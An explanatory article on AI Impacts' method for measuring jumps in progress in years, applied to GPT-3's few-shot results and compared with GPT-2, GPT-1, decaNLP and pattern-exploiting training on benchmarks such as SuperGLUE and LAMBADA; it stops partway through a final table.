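# Language model abilities with no earlier trend, and whether their jumps can be measured in years of progress

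## How is a jump in progress measured in years?

One way to measure the jump made by a new AI system is to calculate how many years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. This requires a record of earlier scores, which some abilities lack because earlier systems scored near zero on them or because nobody tested for them. The standard example is few-shot learning, in which a system does a task after seeing a few examples in its input. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, made few-shot learning prominent.

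GPT-3 is a language model, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) defines as a machine learning model that predicts upcoming words. Given any stretch of text, it assigns a probability to each possible next word. Researchers usually measure how well a model does this by its perplexity, which they compute from the probability the model gives to a text it was not trained on. A lower perplexity is better. A model that always split its probability equally among twenty words, including the right one, would have a perplexity of twenty.

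Perplexity measures only how well a model predicts text. To compare systems on tasks such as translation or answering questions, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The best published score on a benchmark at a given date is the state of the art. When GPT-3 appeared, most state-of-the-art systems on language benchmarks had been fine-tuned, meaning trained further on labelled examples of one task. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), who introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, put the typical number of examples at thousands to hundreds of thousands. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. Few-shot learning leaves the weights unchanged and puts the examples in the prompt, the text that the user gives the model, so researchers class it as a form of in-context learning.

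### The calculation

The years-of-progress measure comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop. The group wanted to know how often technologies of any kind jump ahead of their own trends, as a baseline for what to expect of AI. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* (2019) describes the procedure.

The first step is to choose a measure, and the size of the jump can depend heavily on that choice. For a machine that strips seeds from cotton, one could count the cotton it cleans in a minute under laboratory conditions, the cotton a worker cleans in a day, or the cost of a dollar's worth of clean cotton. A new machine might greatly improve one of these and barely change another. Nuclear weapons are an extreme case. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) estimates that they were about seven thousand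 years ahead of trend in energy released per weight of explosive, while the weak evidence on cost-effectiveness shows no clear progress. The group also excludes measures that would jump for uninteresting reasons, such as those built around a known jump or those almost nobody cares about, like the number of live fish in Times Square.

The researchers next list the best value they can be confident of at each date. They lean towards caution, so they record a figure known only to lie between 10 and 12 as 10. If they know only that an advance came between 2010 and 2015, they date it to 2015.

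They then work out the rate of progress before each record. They treat the earlier trend as linear (the same gain every year) or exponential (the same percentage gain every year) unless it is very clearly something else. They usually treat curves that do not bend upwards as linear, and lean towards exponential in ambiguous cases. The rate is the average between the first and last points of whatever stretch of earlier data seems relevant, not a line of best fit, so the points in between affect it only through the researcher's choice of stretch and of a linear or exponential trend.

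The last step compares the new record with that rate. For a linear trend, the size of the jump in years is

(new score − last score) / yearly gain − years elapsed since the last score

and for an exponential trend it is

ln(new score / last score) / yearly log growth − years elapsed since the last score

where ln is the natural logarithm and the yearly log growth is the average yearly rise in the logarithm of the score over the earlier stretch. The first term in each formula is the time the old trend would have needed to cover the distance. The second takes off the time that really passed.

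In an example from AI Impacts, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new development then raises it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years. If the measure had instead been growing exponentially, by a third of one percent a year (also two units on a base of 600), it would have taken about 86 years to reach 800, and the jump would be about 81 years.

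Because the formula subtracts the elapsed time, it detects only progress that came earlier than expected. If a measure stands still for a century and then makes the whole century's expected progress at once, the formula returns zero, however dramatic the jump looked to people at the time.

The shape of the trend line and the stretch of history it is fitted to are both judgments, and either can create or remove a jump. Between 1637 and 1876, the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest class of warship shows eleven jumps of ten to a hundred years against the usual linear or exponential trends. It shows none against a hyperbola, a curve that steepens faster than any exponential. Land speed records show no jump of ten years or more against a single straight line through the whole history, but four (of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years) against several straight lines, each fitted to part of it.

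### Which jumps count

AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if it amounts to at least ten years of progress at once, and large if it amounts to at least a hundred. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-level ability across the board) gives the example of computer chess, where the best program's rating in 2007 was a bit over five years ahead of trend. That jump is visible on a graph but is only about half the size needed to count as substantial.

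An irregular or sparse data series will produce some large jumps by accident, so a researcher also judges whether each jump clearly departs from a well-established trend. The group calls the jumps that do "robust". There is no formula for this judgment.

AI Impacts has two further rules that affect abilities with no earlier trend. It does not consider a point as a possible discontinuity if there are fewer than two earlier points, since there is then no prior trend to compare it with. It also usually excludes a point if it expects that earlier data are missing, because an apparent jump would be uninformative. For example, in the cotton gin data, two little-known machines from 1747 and 1788 appear more than a thousand years ahead of trend in cotton cleaned per person per day, but AI Impacts comments that this could easily stem from ignorance of early developments. Excluded points can still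 help establish the trend for later ones.

AI Impacts makes some exceptions to these rules, sometimes judging a jump from a related record, as it did for the steamship *Great Eastern*, and treating a measure's first rise above zero separately. But the usual calculation needs at least two earlier scores, and by 2020 hardly anyone had been scoring few-shot learning.

### A trend made of two points

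Two earlier scores are enough to satisfy the rule, but AlexNet shows how little information two scores can give. AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, won the 2012 contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the contest was a benchmark in which every group trained on the same set of about 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories, and the organisers scored all of them on the same held-out test set. AlexNet got 16.4 percent of the test images wrong, compared with 26.2 percent for the next-best team. The vast majority of entries in 2013 were deep convolutional networks, like AlexNet.

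The apparent discontinuity at AlexNet can be judged against only two earlier winning scores, because the contest began in 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky et al., 2014) gives these as error rates of 28.2 percent in 2010 and 25.8 percent in 2011. *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* (AI Impacts, 2020) calls the shape of the earlier curve "entirely ambiguous". Two points are too few to show what kind of curve they lie on. AI Impacts therefore tried three versions of the score: the raw error rate, its logarithm and its reciprocal. It thought the last two were more likely to change at a steady pace, since cutting an error rate from 50 percent to 49 should be easier than cutting it from 2 percent to 1. The figures below are recalculated from the winning scores.

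| Form of the score | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | Change 2010–11 | Change 2011–12 | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate (%) | 28.2 | 25.8 | 16.4 | 2.4 | 9.4 | 2.9 |
| Natural log of error rate | 3.339 | 3.250 | 2.797 | 0.089 | 0.453 | 4.1 |
| 1 / error rate | 0.0355 | 0.0388 | 0.0610 | 0.0033 | 0.0222 | 5.7 |

In the first row, AlexNet's gain of 9.4 points equals 3.9 years of progress at 2.4 points a year, or 2.9 years after subtracting the one year that passed. AI Impacts rounds the three results to three, four and six years, all under the ten-year threshold, so AlexNet does not count as a discontinuity.

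Three calculations agree that AlexNet was not a discontinuity, but their agreement is weak evidence because all three take their rate of progress from the same single interval. If the 2011 winner had made 27.2 percent errors instead of 25.8, the jump would come to about ten, thirteen or eighteen years, depending on the row, and AlexNet would be on or over the line for a discontinuity. If that winner, a team from Xerox's European research centre, had not entered, the best remaining score that year would have been 31.0 percent, worse than the year before, and there would have been no gain to extrapolate. The published figure of three to six years is calculated correctly, but it depends on one team's decision to compete. The calculations therefore leave open whether AlexNet was a discontinuity on this benchmark.

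### What the investigation found

AI Impacts gathered around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, and by 2020 it had examined 38 trends in 21 areas, from bridge spans to superconductors. Twenty of the trends had at least one discontinuity of ten years or more, and fifteen had at least one of a hundred years or more. The researchers considered only 20 of the 88 discontinuities they found robust, and 14 were both robust and large. Those 14 came from ten separate events. Neither of the two AI trends, image recognition and chess, had a jump of more than ten years.

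AI Impacts found discontinuities in 20 of 38 trends, but it chose those trends because they looked likely to contain them. It therefore offers its figures as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are. Discontinuities appeared in 13 of the 16 trends in what it calls product features, such as the size of a ship, but in only two of the six trends that were closer to measuring a product's overall performance. A benchmark score for a language model probably belongs nearer the second group, though six trends is a small sample.

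Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to avoid the selection problem in *a prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors presumably did not have discontinuities in mind, and judged that 12 of them had seen a big discontinuity. He guessed that about a third of the 12 would pass AI Impacts' test for large and robust jumps, which gives 4 in 50, or 8 percent. The comparable figure for the trends in AI Impacts' hand-picked collection is 32 percent.

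Sempere mostly read the encyclopaedia entry for each technology and used his judgment. This is less rigorous, as he admits, but it let him include technologies with no numerical record, to which the years-of-progress formula cannot be applied. The two approaches do not agree very well on the technologies they both cover. According to a reply from the AI Impacts side, the group had already investigated eight of his 50 technologies. Sempere had marked seven of these as plausibly big discontinuities, while AI Impacts' calculations had found big discontinuities in three.

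## What did GPT-3's few-shot results show?

Hardly anyone had scored few-shot learning before 2020, so Brown and colleagues had to produce much of the data themselves. They tested GPT-3 and seven smaller models on more than two dozen existing datasets and several tasks they invented. The scores below are historical. Putting examples in a prompt is now common, but many tasks no longer need them because developers have since trained models to follow plain instructions.

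### Learning from the prompt

A language model continues whatever text it receives. If the text contains several solved examples of a task and then an unsolved one, a likely continuation is the missing solution. One of the 2020 tests used words with a random punctuation mark or space between the letters. A prompt for it could look like this:

```
Recover the original word.
s.t/o!n e = stone
h!a.m/m e-r = hammer
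c/a n.d!l e =
```

A model that has picked up the pattern continues with "candle". Its weights don't change, so it keeps nothing from the examples once the prompt is gone.

Brown and colleagues distinguish three settings by the number of solved examples in the prompt. In the zero-shot setting, the model gets only an instruction in ordinary language. In the one-shot setting, it also gets one example. In the few-shot setting, it gets as many examples as fit into its context window, the most text it can take in at once. The context window of these models was 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), which typically left room for 10 to 100 examples. On the task above, GPT-3 recovered 8 percent of the words from the instruction alone, 45 percent with one example and 67 percent with a hundred.

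The researchers thought that one-shot tests, and sometimes zero-shot tests, gave the fairest comparison with people, who often get one demonstration when they take on a new task. They also warned that zero-shot tests can be unfairly hard. For example, a request for a table of world records in the 200 metres doesn't specify what the table should contain.

GPT-3's few-shot scores relied on slightly more labelled data than the name suggests. Where a dataset had a separate development set (labelled examples for adjusting a system before the final test), the researchers used it to compare different numbers of examples in the prompt, then used the best number in the final test. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho criticise earlier work in general for using many held-out examples to choose settings and prompt wording, and they reserve the term "true few-shot learning"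 for cases where no such examples are available. Someone with only a few labelled examples would probably have scored somewhat lower than the published results.

### Eight models and a check for leaked tests

The eight models ranged from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The largest, GPT-3 itself, had ten times as many parameters as any earlier non-sparse language model. All eight used nearly the same design as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and trained on the same amount of text, 300 billion tokens, so differences between their scores come mainly from size.

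Each of the seven smaller models is at most three times as large as the one below it, but GPT-3 is more than thirteen times as large as the next model down, which has 13 billion parameters. If GPT-3 has an ability that the 13-billion-parameter model lacks, the experiment cannot show whether the ability would appear gradually or suddenly between those sizes.

For multiple-choice questions, the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers. For open questions, they let the model write an answer and scored it by the benchmark's usual rule.

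Much of the training text came from the web, so it might have contained the test questions. The researchers tried to remove them before training, but a bug left some in, and retraining GPT-3 would have cost too much. Instead, they made a clean version of each benchmark by dropping every example that shared a run of thirteen words with the training text, and compared GPT-3's scores on the clean and full versions. This removed more than half the examples in a quarter of the benchmarks, but most scores barely changed.

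Among the exceptions, the score on PIQA, a test of everyday physics, fell by three points on the clean version, and the researchers marked it as doubtful. LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, had substantial genuine overlap with the training data, but its clean score was within half a point of the full one. Brown and colleagues acknowledged that easier clean examples could hide a gain from memorised answers. They thought this unlikely because so many of the differences were close to zero.

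The leak also prevented some comparisons with earlier results. GPT-3's training text contained almost all of four Wikipedia-based benchmarks that OpenAI had used for GPT-2, so the researchers reported no GPT-3 scores on them.

### Scores against earlier systems

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for every benchmark except CoQA and SuperGLUE. CoQA uses F1, a score out of 100 that measures how closely an answer's words match the reference answer, and SuperGLUE averages the scores on eight tasks.

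| Benchmark | Task | GPT-3 zero-shot | GPT-3 few-shot | Best earlier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | Last word of a passage | 76.2 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia questions | 64.3 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| CoQA | Questions in a conversation about a text | 81.5 | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| SuperGLUE | Eight language tasks | 58.2 (development set) | 71.8 | 89.0 |
| Natural Questions | Factual questions | 14.6 | 29.9 | 44.5 |
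| ANLI, round 3 | Whether one statement follows from another | 34.5 | 40.2 | 48.3 |
| ANLI, round 1 | The same, different questions | 34.6 | 36.8 | 73.8 |
| RACE-h | High-school English exams | 45.5 | 46.8 | 90.0 |

The best earlier score came from a fine-tuned system in every row except LAMBADA. On TriviaQA, the earlier record holder could also look up documents. The best fine-tuned system that answered from memory, as GPT-3 did, scored 60.5 percent, more than ten points below GPT-3. On Natural Questions, the best fine-tuned system working from memory scored 36.6 percent, and GPT-3 fell short of that too.

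GPT-3's scores on the tasks in the SuperGLUE average varied widely. It got 92 percent on COPA, which asks for the cause or effect of an event; the record was 94.8. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it got 49.4 percent, about what guessing would give. ANLI, where guessing gives about 33 percent, also requires comparing two pieces of text. Brown and colleagues identified such comparisons as a general weakness of GPT-3.

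The existing record was sometimes unclear. GPT-3 scored 39.2 on French-to-English translation by the standard BLEU measure, and the best supervised result the researchers could find was 35.0. They did not claim a record, because they did not know the translation literature well and suspected the benchmark was no longer competitive.

GPT-3 mostly fell short of the best accuracy that earlier systems had reached on benchmarks, including systems trained for the task. It scored 71.8 on SuperGLUE, 17 points below the record, so the years-of-progress formula has no advance to measure there. Accuracy without training on the task is a separate measure. Given fewer than eight examples per SuperGLUE task, GPT-3 beat a fine-tuned version of BERT-Large, a well-known earlier model that had trained on about 125,000 examples. That may have been a great advance, but nobody could express it in years without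 earlier scores obtained under the same restriction.

LAMBADA is a partial exception. It has no labelled training set, and the earlier record was held by another language model, Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG. Critics of scaling had pointed out that a doubling of model size had recently raised the LAMBADA record by only 1.5 points. GPT-3 was about ten times the size of Turing-NLG, or 3.4 doublings, so at that rate it would have scored about 73 percent. It scored 76 percent zero-shot and 86 percent few-shot. Like the AlexNet calculation, this extrapolation uses a single interval, and it measures progress per doubling of model size rather than per year.

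Much of the gap between 76 and 86 percent probably comes from the prompt's format. The answer to a LAMBADA question is always exactly one word. The examples in a few-shot prompt show this, but without them a model gives some probability to continuations that the test counts as wrong.

### How the scores changed with size

On most tasks, Brown and colleagues found fairly smooth improvement with model size in all three settings. A few tasks behaved differently. These are few-shot scores, in percent:

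| Parameters | TriviaQA | Removing inserted symbols | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition | ANLI, round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 7.0 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.15 | 32.1 |
| 350 million | 16.3 | 0.3 | 4.1 | 0.45 | 32.5 |
| 760 million | 26.5 | 2.2 | 3.5 | 0.30 | 30.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 32.1 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 0.55 | 32.5 |
| 2.7 billion | 42.3 | 6.6 | 8.9 | 0.75 | 33.5 |
| 6.7 billion | 51.6 | 11.0 | 11.9 | 0.90 | 33.1 |
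| 13 billion | 57.5 | 27.3 | 55.5 | 8.4 | 33.3 |
| 175 billion | 71.2 | 67.2 | 100.0 | 80.4 | 36.8 |

TriviaQA scores rise with each larger model. ANLI scores stay near chance until the largest model, which does only a little better. Three-digit addition scores stay below one percent for the six smallest models, then reach 8 percent with the seventh and 80 percent with the largest. A forecaster who had seen only those six models could have made a reasonable guess about GPT-3's TriviaQA score but would have had little basis for predicting its three-digit addition score.

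The paper also reports that the gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores often widened as models grew, and suggests that larger models might be better at learning from the prompt. On LAMBADA, for example, using a fill-in-the-blank format with examples lowered the smallest model's score from 43 to 22 percent but raised GPT-3's from 76 to 86 percent.

On other tasks the finding is less clear. On WebQuestions, another set of factual questions, the gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores grew from 4 points in the smallest model to 27 in GPT-3, but the few-shot score was about three times the zero-shot score in both models. On TriviaQA the gap narrowed from about 16 points in the 13-billion model to 7 in GPT-3. The researchers' average over 42 benchmarks does show the few-shot advantage growing with model size, though they warned against treating it as a rigorous measure.

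### Arithmetic

Arithmetic became the best-known example of an ability that smaller models lacked. Brown and colleagues wrote ten tests, each with 2,000 randomly generated problems in plain language, and put 50 solved problems in the few-shot prompt. An answer counted only if it was exactly right. GPT-3 scored 100 percent on two-digit addition, 80 percent on three-digit addition and 29 percent on two-digit multiplication. It got about 25 percent on four-digit sums and 9 to 10 percent on five-digit sums. With no examples, it got 77 percent on two-digit addition, more than the 13-billion-parameter model got with 50.

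To check whether GPT-3 had memorised the answers, the researchers searched its training text for the three-digit problems and found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. The search covered only two ways of writing each problem, so it might have missed some. Many of GPT-3's wrong answers came from slips such as failing to carry a one, which suggests calculation more than recall. Researchers have since disputed how much of the jump comes from a scoring rule that gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit.

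The eight models' scores on each arithmetic task don't give the yearly rate of improvement that the years-of-progress formula needs. OpenAI presented all eight models at once, so the scores show how arithmetic improved with model size but not how fast it had been improving over time.

### A disappointing paper?

Brown and colleagues announced GPT-3 on 28 May 2020. Within days, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020) argued in *GPT-3: a disappointing paper* that the results were much less novel than they looked. Nostalgebraist was an enthusiastic user of GPT-2 and had written a good deal about similar models.

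nostalgebraist complained, in part, that GPT-3 was only a larger GPT-2. In this view, GPT-2 had been an advance because it showed what greater size could do before people knew, but several groups had since built bigger models and GPT-3 was just another step in the same direction. nostalgebraist also thought the researchers cared too much about benchmark scores, where often the best they could report was that a huge model matched much older fine-tuned ones.

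A more specific objection was to the word "learning", since a model that really learned from its prompt should keep scoring higher as it is given more examples. Most of the charts plotted scores against model size, and nostalgebraist found only two that plotted them against the number of examples. The SuperGLUE chart rose from zero examples to one and was then almost flat. The underlying scores mostly fit that description. GPT-3's average on the development set was 58.2 with no examples, 68.9 with one and 73.2 with thirty-two, so the first example added more than twice as much as the next thirty-one. The other chart, for the task of removing inserted symbols, shows much more improvement from later examples, and nostalgebraist conceded that it was more impressive.

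According to nostalgebraist, the arithmetic tests were a poor way to study few-shot learning. GPT-3 might have learned arithmetic from its training text, in which case it would need at most a hint that the task is arithmetic, and a fiftieth solved example should add nothing to the first forty-nine. Or it might have a general ability to work out unfamiliar rules from examples, which would be astonishing in a language model and deserve far more attention than it got.

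GPT-3's scores on two-digit addition fit the idea that the examples only identify the task. It got 76.9 percent with no examples, 99.6 with one and 100 with fifty. Three-digit addition fits the idea less well, since GPT-3 got 34 percent with no examples, 66 with one and 80 with fifty. The extra examples helped, but GPT-3 can't have learned addition from the prompt alone, because it solved a third of the problems without any examples.

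Brown and colleagues had expressed much the same uncertainty. They wrote that few-shot learning might range from recognising a task seen in training to learning a new one from scratch, and that GPT-3's place in this range could vary by task. They thought it must have learned to translate during training, but that unscrambling words and using invented words were more likely to be learned from scratch.

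The result nostalgebraist found most remarkable was GPT-3's use of invented words. The researchers gave it definitions of made-up words and asked it to use each in a sentence, and every sentence was at least plausible. But GPT-3 wrote only five sentences, following an example written by people, and the researchers gave no score and tried no larger sample. The 2020 paper therefore provides only an anecdote, rather than a first data point, on a task where earlier systems had struggled.

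By the author's own account, the post drew very critical comments, and many readers rejected the claim that the few-shot scores were unimpressive. In the comments under *GPT-3*, a reader asked what someone could have predicted in advance. The author answered that language modelling scores would improve as they had with earlier, smaller models, that zero-shot and few-shot scores would improve similarly, and that fine-tuned systems would stay well ahead on most tasks. That is a fair description of the results, but the author gave it after seeing them and included no numbers, so it cannot show whether GPT-3's scores were ahead of what people expected.

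Other researchers were more impressed by the same facts. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) summarises an October 2020 meeting at which researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and other universities discussed GPT-3. Participants found it remarkable that the ability to learn new tasks from examples had come merely from making the model and its training data larger. One compared the steadiness of the improvement to a law of physics. nostalgebraist agreed that the improvement had followed predictably from size, but counted this as a reason to be unimpressed.

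In a later review, nostalgebraist stood by most of the criticism, including the view that calling few-shot prompting a kind of learning had confused people. In a subsequent post, *larger language models may disappoint you*, nostalgebraist repeated the main claims and asked how much larger a model must be to be noticeably smarter. Ten times might be enough, or the necessary increase might be hopelessly large.

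In the review, nostalgebraist also withdrew some points, now accepting that it was valuable to see what happened at a much larger scale, even if the answer was "nothing especially novel". nostalgebraist had assumed that nobody would use few-shot prompting in practice, and was surprised when OpenAI released a service that let outside developers send prompts to GPT-3. If people always fine-tune a model before using it, the comparisons that matter are with fine-tuned systems, and GPT-3 lost most of those. Once people began to use models through prompts alone, accuracy without task-specific training became a practical measure of progress.

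## What could earlier systems do with only a few examples?

Researchers put solved examples into language model prompts before GPT-3. Brown and colleagues describe their use of in-context learning as similar to what OpenAI had done with GPT-2 fifteen months earlier. They added a much larger model and a systematic comparison of prompts with no examples, one example and many. The method of few-shot learning therefore did not begin with GPT-3, but the ability could have, if earlier systems gained almost nothing from the examples.

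An earlier score can be missing or negligible because researchers ran the test and found a score near zero, because they ran it but published only a chart or a remark, or because nobody ran it. Only a near-zero score is evidence that a system lacked the ability, and even that can mislead. GPT-3 scored 0.0 percent on WiC when its prompt contained no examples, although guessing gives about 50 percent. Schick and Schütze (2020) reported this score in *It's Not Just Size That Matters* but did not know the reason for it.

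### GPT-2's prompted scores

GPT-2 appeared in February 2019. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues proposed that a language model might do tasks nobody had trained it for because web pages contain accidental demonstrations of them. For example, a news story may quote a French sentence and then give the English, so a model has to learn some translation to predict such pages well. The researchers trained four models, with 117 million, 345 million, 762 million and 1.5 billion parameters, on about eight million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The name GPT-2 originally referred only to the largest model.

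Radford and colleagues tested GPT-2 on translation by prompting it with pairs of the form "english sentence = french sentence", followed by a new English sentence and an equals sign. For Natural Questions, they gave it sample questions and answers, which showed the model that answers should be short. They called all their results zero-shot because they had not trained GPT-2 on any of the tasks. Brown and colleagues found this use of the word ambiguous. By their definitions, GPT-2's scores on translation and Natural Questions are few-shot scores.

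| Test | Solved examples in the prompt | GPT-2 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Yes | 4.1% | 1.0%, by giving the commonest answer to each type of question |
| English to French | Yes | 5 BLEU | Slightly more, by replacing each word from a word list |
| French to English | Yes | 11.5 BLEU | 33.5, the best system trained without translated sentence pairs |
| CoQA | Only earlier turns of the same conversation | 55 F1 | 89, people |
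| News summaries | No | 21.4 ROUGE | 21.0, three random sentences from the article |
| Winograd schemas (what a pronoun refers to) | No | 70.7% | About 64%, the earlier best |
| LAMBADA | No | 63.2% | 59.2%, the earlier best |

BLEU and ROUGE both measure how far a text's wording overlaps with a version written by a person.

GPT-2's three scores with solved examples are low enough that "scored near zero" is a fair description. But its 4.1 percent on Natural Questions was not noise. GPT-2 answered 5.3 times as many questions correctly as the smallest of the four models, which scored about 0.8 percent, no better than the 1.0 percent baseline. GPT-2 was also right on 63 percent of the one percent of questions where it assigned its answer the highest probability. The test was hard for people too, and one of the researchers, who had thought himself good at trivia, got only 14 right out of a hundred.

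Translation to and from French was a poor test of whether GPT-2 could learn from examples, because its training text contained very little French. The researchers had removed non-English pages, and a later check found only about 10 megabytes of French, roughly 500 times less than earlier work on translation without paired sentences had used. A model that has hardly seen French will translate badly whatever its prompt contains. The low scores could therefore come from missing vocabulary, which makes them weak evidence about whether GPT-2 could work out a task from its prompt.

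The results also don't show how much the examples helped, because the researchers gave no scores for the same two tests without the examples. They made a similar comparison only for summaries, where they prompted GPT-2 by adding "TL;DR:" after the article. Without this hint, its average ROUGE score fell from 21.4 to 15.0. So the wording of a prompt could already change the model's output, although even with the hint the summaries were barely better than sentences picked at random.

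GPT-2's score of 55 F1 on CoQA is the clearest case of an earlier result far above zero. The model received a document, the conversation about it so far, and a marker for the next answer. It matched or beat three of the four baseline systems, which had trained on more than 127,000 labelled questions. The prompt contained no examples from other documents, but the earlier turns of the conversation showed what an answer should look like. GPT-2 often relied on shortcuts, such as answering a "who" question with any name from the document. Brown and colleagues later cited the result as evidence that prompting lagged far behind fine-tuning, since it was more than 35 points below the state of the art by 2020.

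The published record is thinner for the three smaller GPT-2 models. Radford and colleagues gave exact scores on tests of language modelling, including LAMBADA, where accuracy rose with model size from 46.0 to 55.5, 60.1 and 63.2 percent. For CoQA, translation, summaries and Natural Questions, they mostly showed the smaller models as points on a chart, so readers had no table of exact scores from which to work out a trend. The paper did not test arithmetic or the removal of inserted symbols at any model size, and these were the abilities that looked most sudden in GPT-3.

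### Two systems from 2018

GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, had about as many parameters as the smallest GPT-2 model. Its main results came from fine-tuning, but Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues also tested it before any fine-tuning in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. They wanted to know why training on plain text helped so much with later tasks, and suspected that the model was learning parts of those tasks during that training.

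The researchers used a different method for each of four tests. To judge whether a film review was favourable, they added the word "very" to the end and compared the probabilities the model gave to "positive" and "negative" as the next word. For school exam questions, they chose the answer with the highest probability given the passage and question. To work out what a pronoun referred to, they replaced it with each candidate and kept the one that made the rest of the sentence more probable. To judge whether a sentence was grammatical, they checked whether the average probability of its words was above a threshold.

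Scores on all four rose steadily during training. The researchers published only curves, rescaled to run from random guessing to the state of the art, and gave no exact scores. GPT-1's zero-shot ability therefore belongs with the tests whose scores went unreported. The researchers did not test GPT-1 with solved examples in the prompt. It could take in only 512 tokens, a quarter of GPT-3's window, so a prompt of many long examples would not have fitted.

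The same chart includes an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read. GPT-1 is a transformer, which can look back directly at every earlier token in its window. The LSTM's zero-shot scores varied more, which the researchers took as a sign that the transformer's design helps. Both models were small, so the comparison is weak evidence about what a much larger recurrent network could do.

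Another recurrent system of that year could take its instructions in ordinary language. In *The Natural Language Decathlon*, McCann, Keskar and colleagues (2018) trained one network on ten tasks at once by rewriting each task as questions about a text. Translation became "What is the translation from English to German?" and sentiment analysis became a question about whether a review was positive or negative. The network combined LSTMs with attention and had no task-specific parts.

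They then tried it on datasets it had not trained on, without changing its weights. It labelled 82.1 percent of Amazon reviews and 80.8 percent of Yelp reviews correctly. Guessing between the two labels would give about 50 percent. On SNLI, where the system must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, it scored 62 percent, compared with 87 percent after fine-tuning. Replacing the labels "positive" and "negative" in the question with new ones, "happy" and "angry", lowered its accuracy only slightly.

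These are respectable zero-shot scores from two years before GPT-3, but they are not evidence of the same ability. The network's ten training tasks included sentiment analysis of film reviews and a close relative of SNLI with almost 400,000 labelled examples, so it was doing familiar tasks on new text. McCann and colleagues did not test it with solved examples in its input, so it has no few-shot score.

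The pronoun task, one of the ten, shows how poorly a 2018 system could learn from few labeled examples. It had only 80 training examples. The best version of the network trained on that task alone got 52.4 percent, and the version with the best total over all ten tasks got 48.4 percent. Both scores are close to the 50 percent expected from guessing between two candidates.

### Fewer labels through fine-tuning

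By 2020, researchers in a separate line of work were training systems on few labelled examples. The natural measure for this work is the number of labelled examples a system needs to reach a given accuracy. This measure applies to both fine-tuned and prompted systems because it doesn't depend on whether the weights change.

Before GPT-3, researchers were already measuring how well language systems learn from a few examples. In 2019, Dani Yogatama and colleagues at DeepMind proposed scoring a system by how quickly it learns a new task as it receives more labelled examples. The same year, Trapit Bansal and colleagues tested fine-tuning methods on seventeen language tasks with as few as four examples per label. Radford and colleagues wrote in the GPT-2 paper that machine learning systems usually needed hundreds to thousands of examples.

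Timo Schick and Hinrich Schütze introduced pattern-exploiting training in January 2020, four months before GPT-3. Ordinary fine-tuning replaces the part of a language model that predicts words with a new part that predicts labels, which has little to learn from when there are only a few examples. Pattern-exploiting training keeps the part that predicts words and turns each example into a sentence with a gap for it to fill.

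To classify restaurant reviews, for example, a researcher writes a pattern that adds "It was ___." to the end of each review, and chooses "great" to stand for a good review and "terrible" for a bad one. The model already gives "terrible" a higher probability after a complaint, so training on the labelled examples only has to strengthen that tendency. Since some patterns work better than others, the method trains several models on each of several patterns and combines their predictions to label a larger set of unlabelled examples. It then trains a final classifier on those labels.

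RTE, which tests whether a system can tell if one sentence follows from another, gives a rough idea of how far the need for labelled examples fell. It belongs both to SuperGLUE and to the older collection that SuperGLUE replaced, so its scores go back to 2018. GPT-1 trained on all 2,490 labelled pairs and got 56.0 percent of the test right. A recurrent network that had also trained on related tasks got 61.7 percent. In 2020, a model trained on 32 pairs with the pattern method got 67.2 percent, and GPT-3 got 69.0 percent with 32 pairs in its prompt. Both did better than the earlier systems with about one-eightieth of the labels. RTE is one small dataset, and GPT-1 did worse on it than on most others, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

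### Smaller and older models on GPT-3's test

The 67.2 percent on RTE comes from an experiment that Schick and Schütze published in September 2020 as a direct response to GPT-3. For each of the eight SuperGLUE tasks, they used 32 labelled examples, the same number that GPT-3 had in its prompt, and up to 20,000 unlabelled ones. Their model, ALBERT, has 223 million parameters, and GPT-3 has 785 times as many. ALBERT is a masked language model, which learns to fill gaps in text using the words on both sides, while GPT models use only the words before.

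ALBERT averaged 74.0 on the SuperGLUE test, compared with 71.8 for GPT-3, and a version that repeated the labelling step several times reached 75.4. Training took a few hours on a single graphics processor. GPT-3 still beat both versions by about one point on COPA and by about five on a task that involves filling in the missing name in a news story. On WiC, all three scored between 49 and 51 percent, which is no better than guessing.

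The researchers then varied the model and the method on three of the tasks. Two of these, including RTE, test whether one statement follows from another, and the third consists of questions about a passage. The table gives the average over the three tasks, with 32 labelled examples in every row but the first. The averages for the two smaller GPT-3 models are recalculated from their scores on each task.

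| Model | Parameters | How it used the examples | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 223 million | No labelled examples | 38.5 |
| ALBERT | 223 million | Ordinary fine-tuning | 43.0 |
| GPT-3 family | 350 million | In the prompt | 44.0 |
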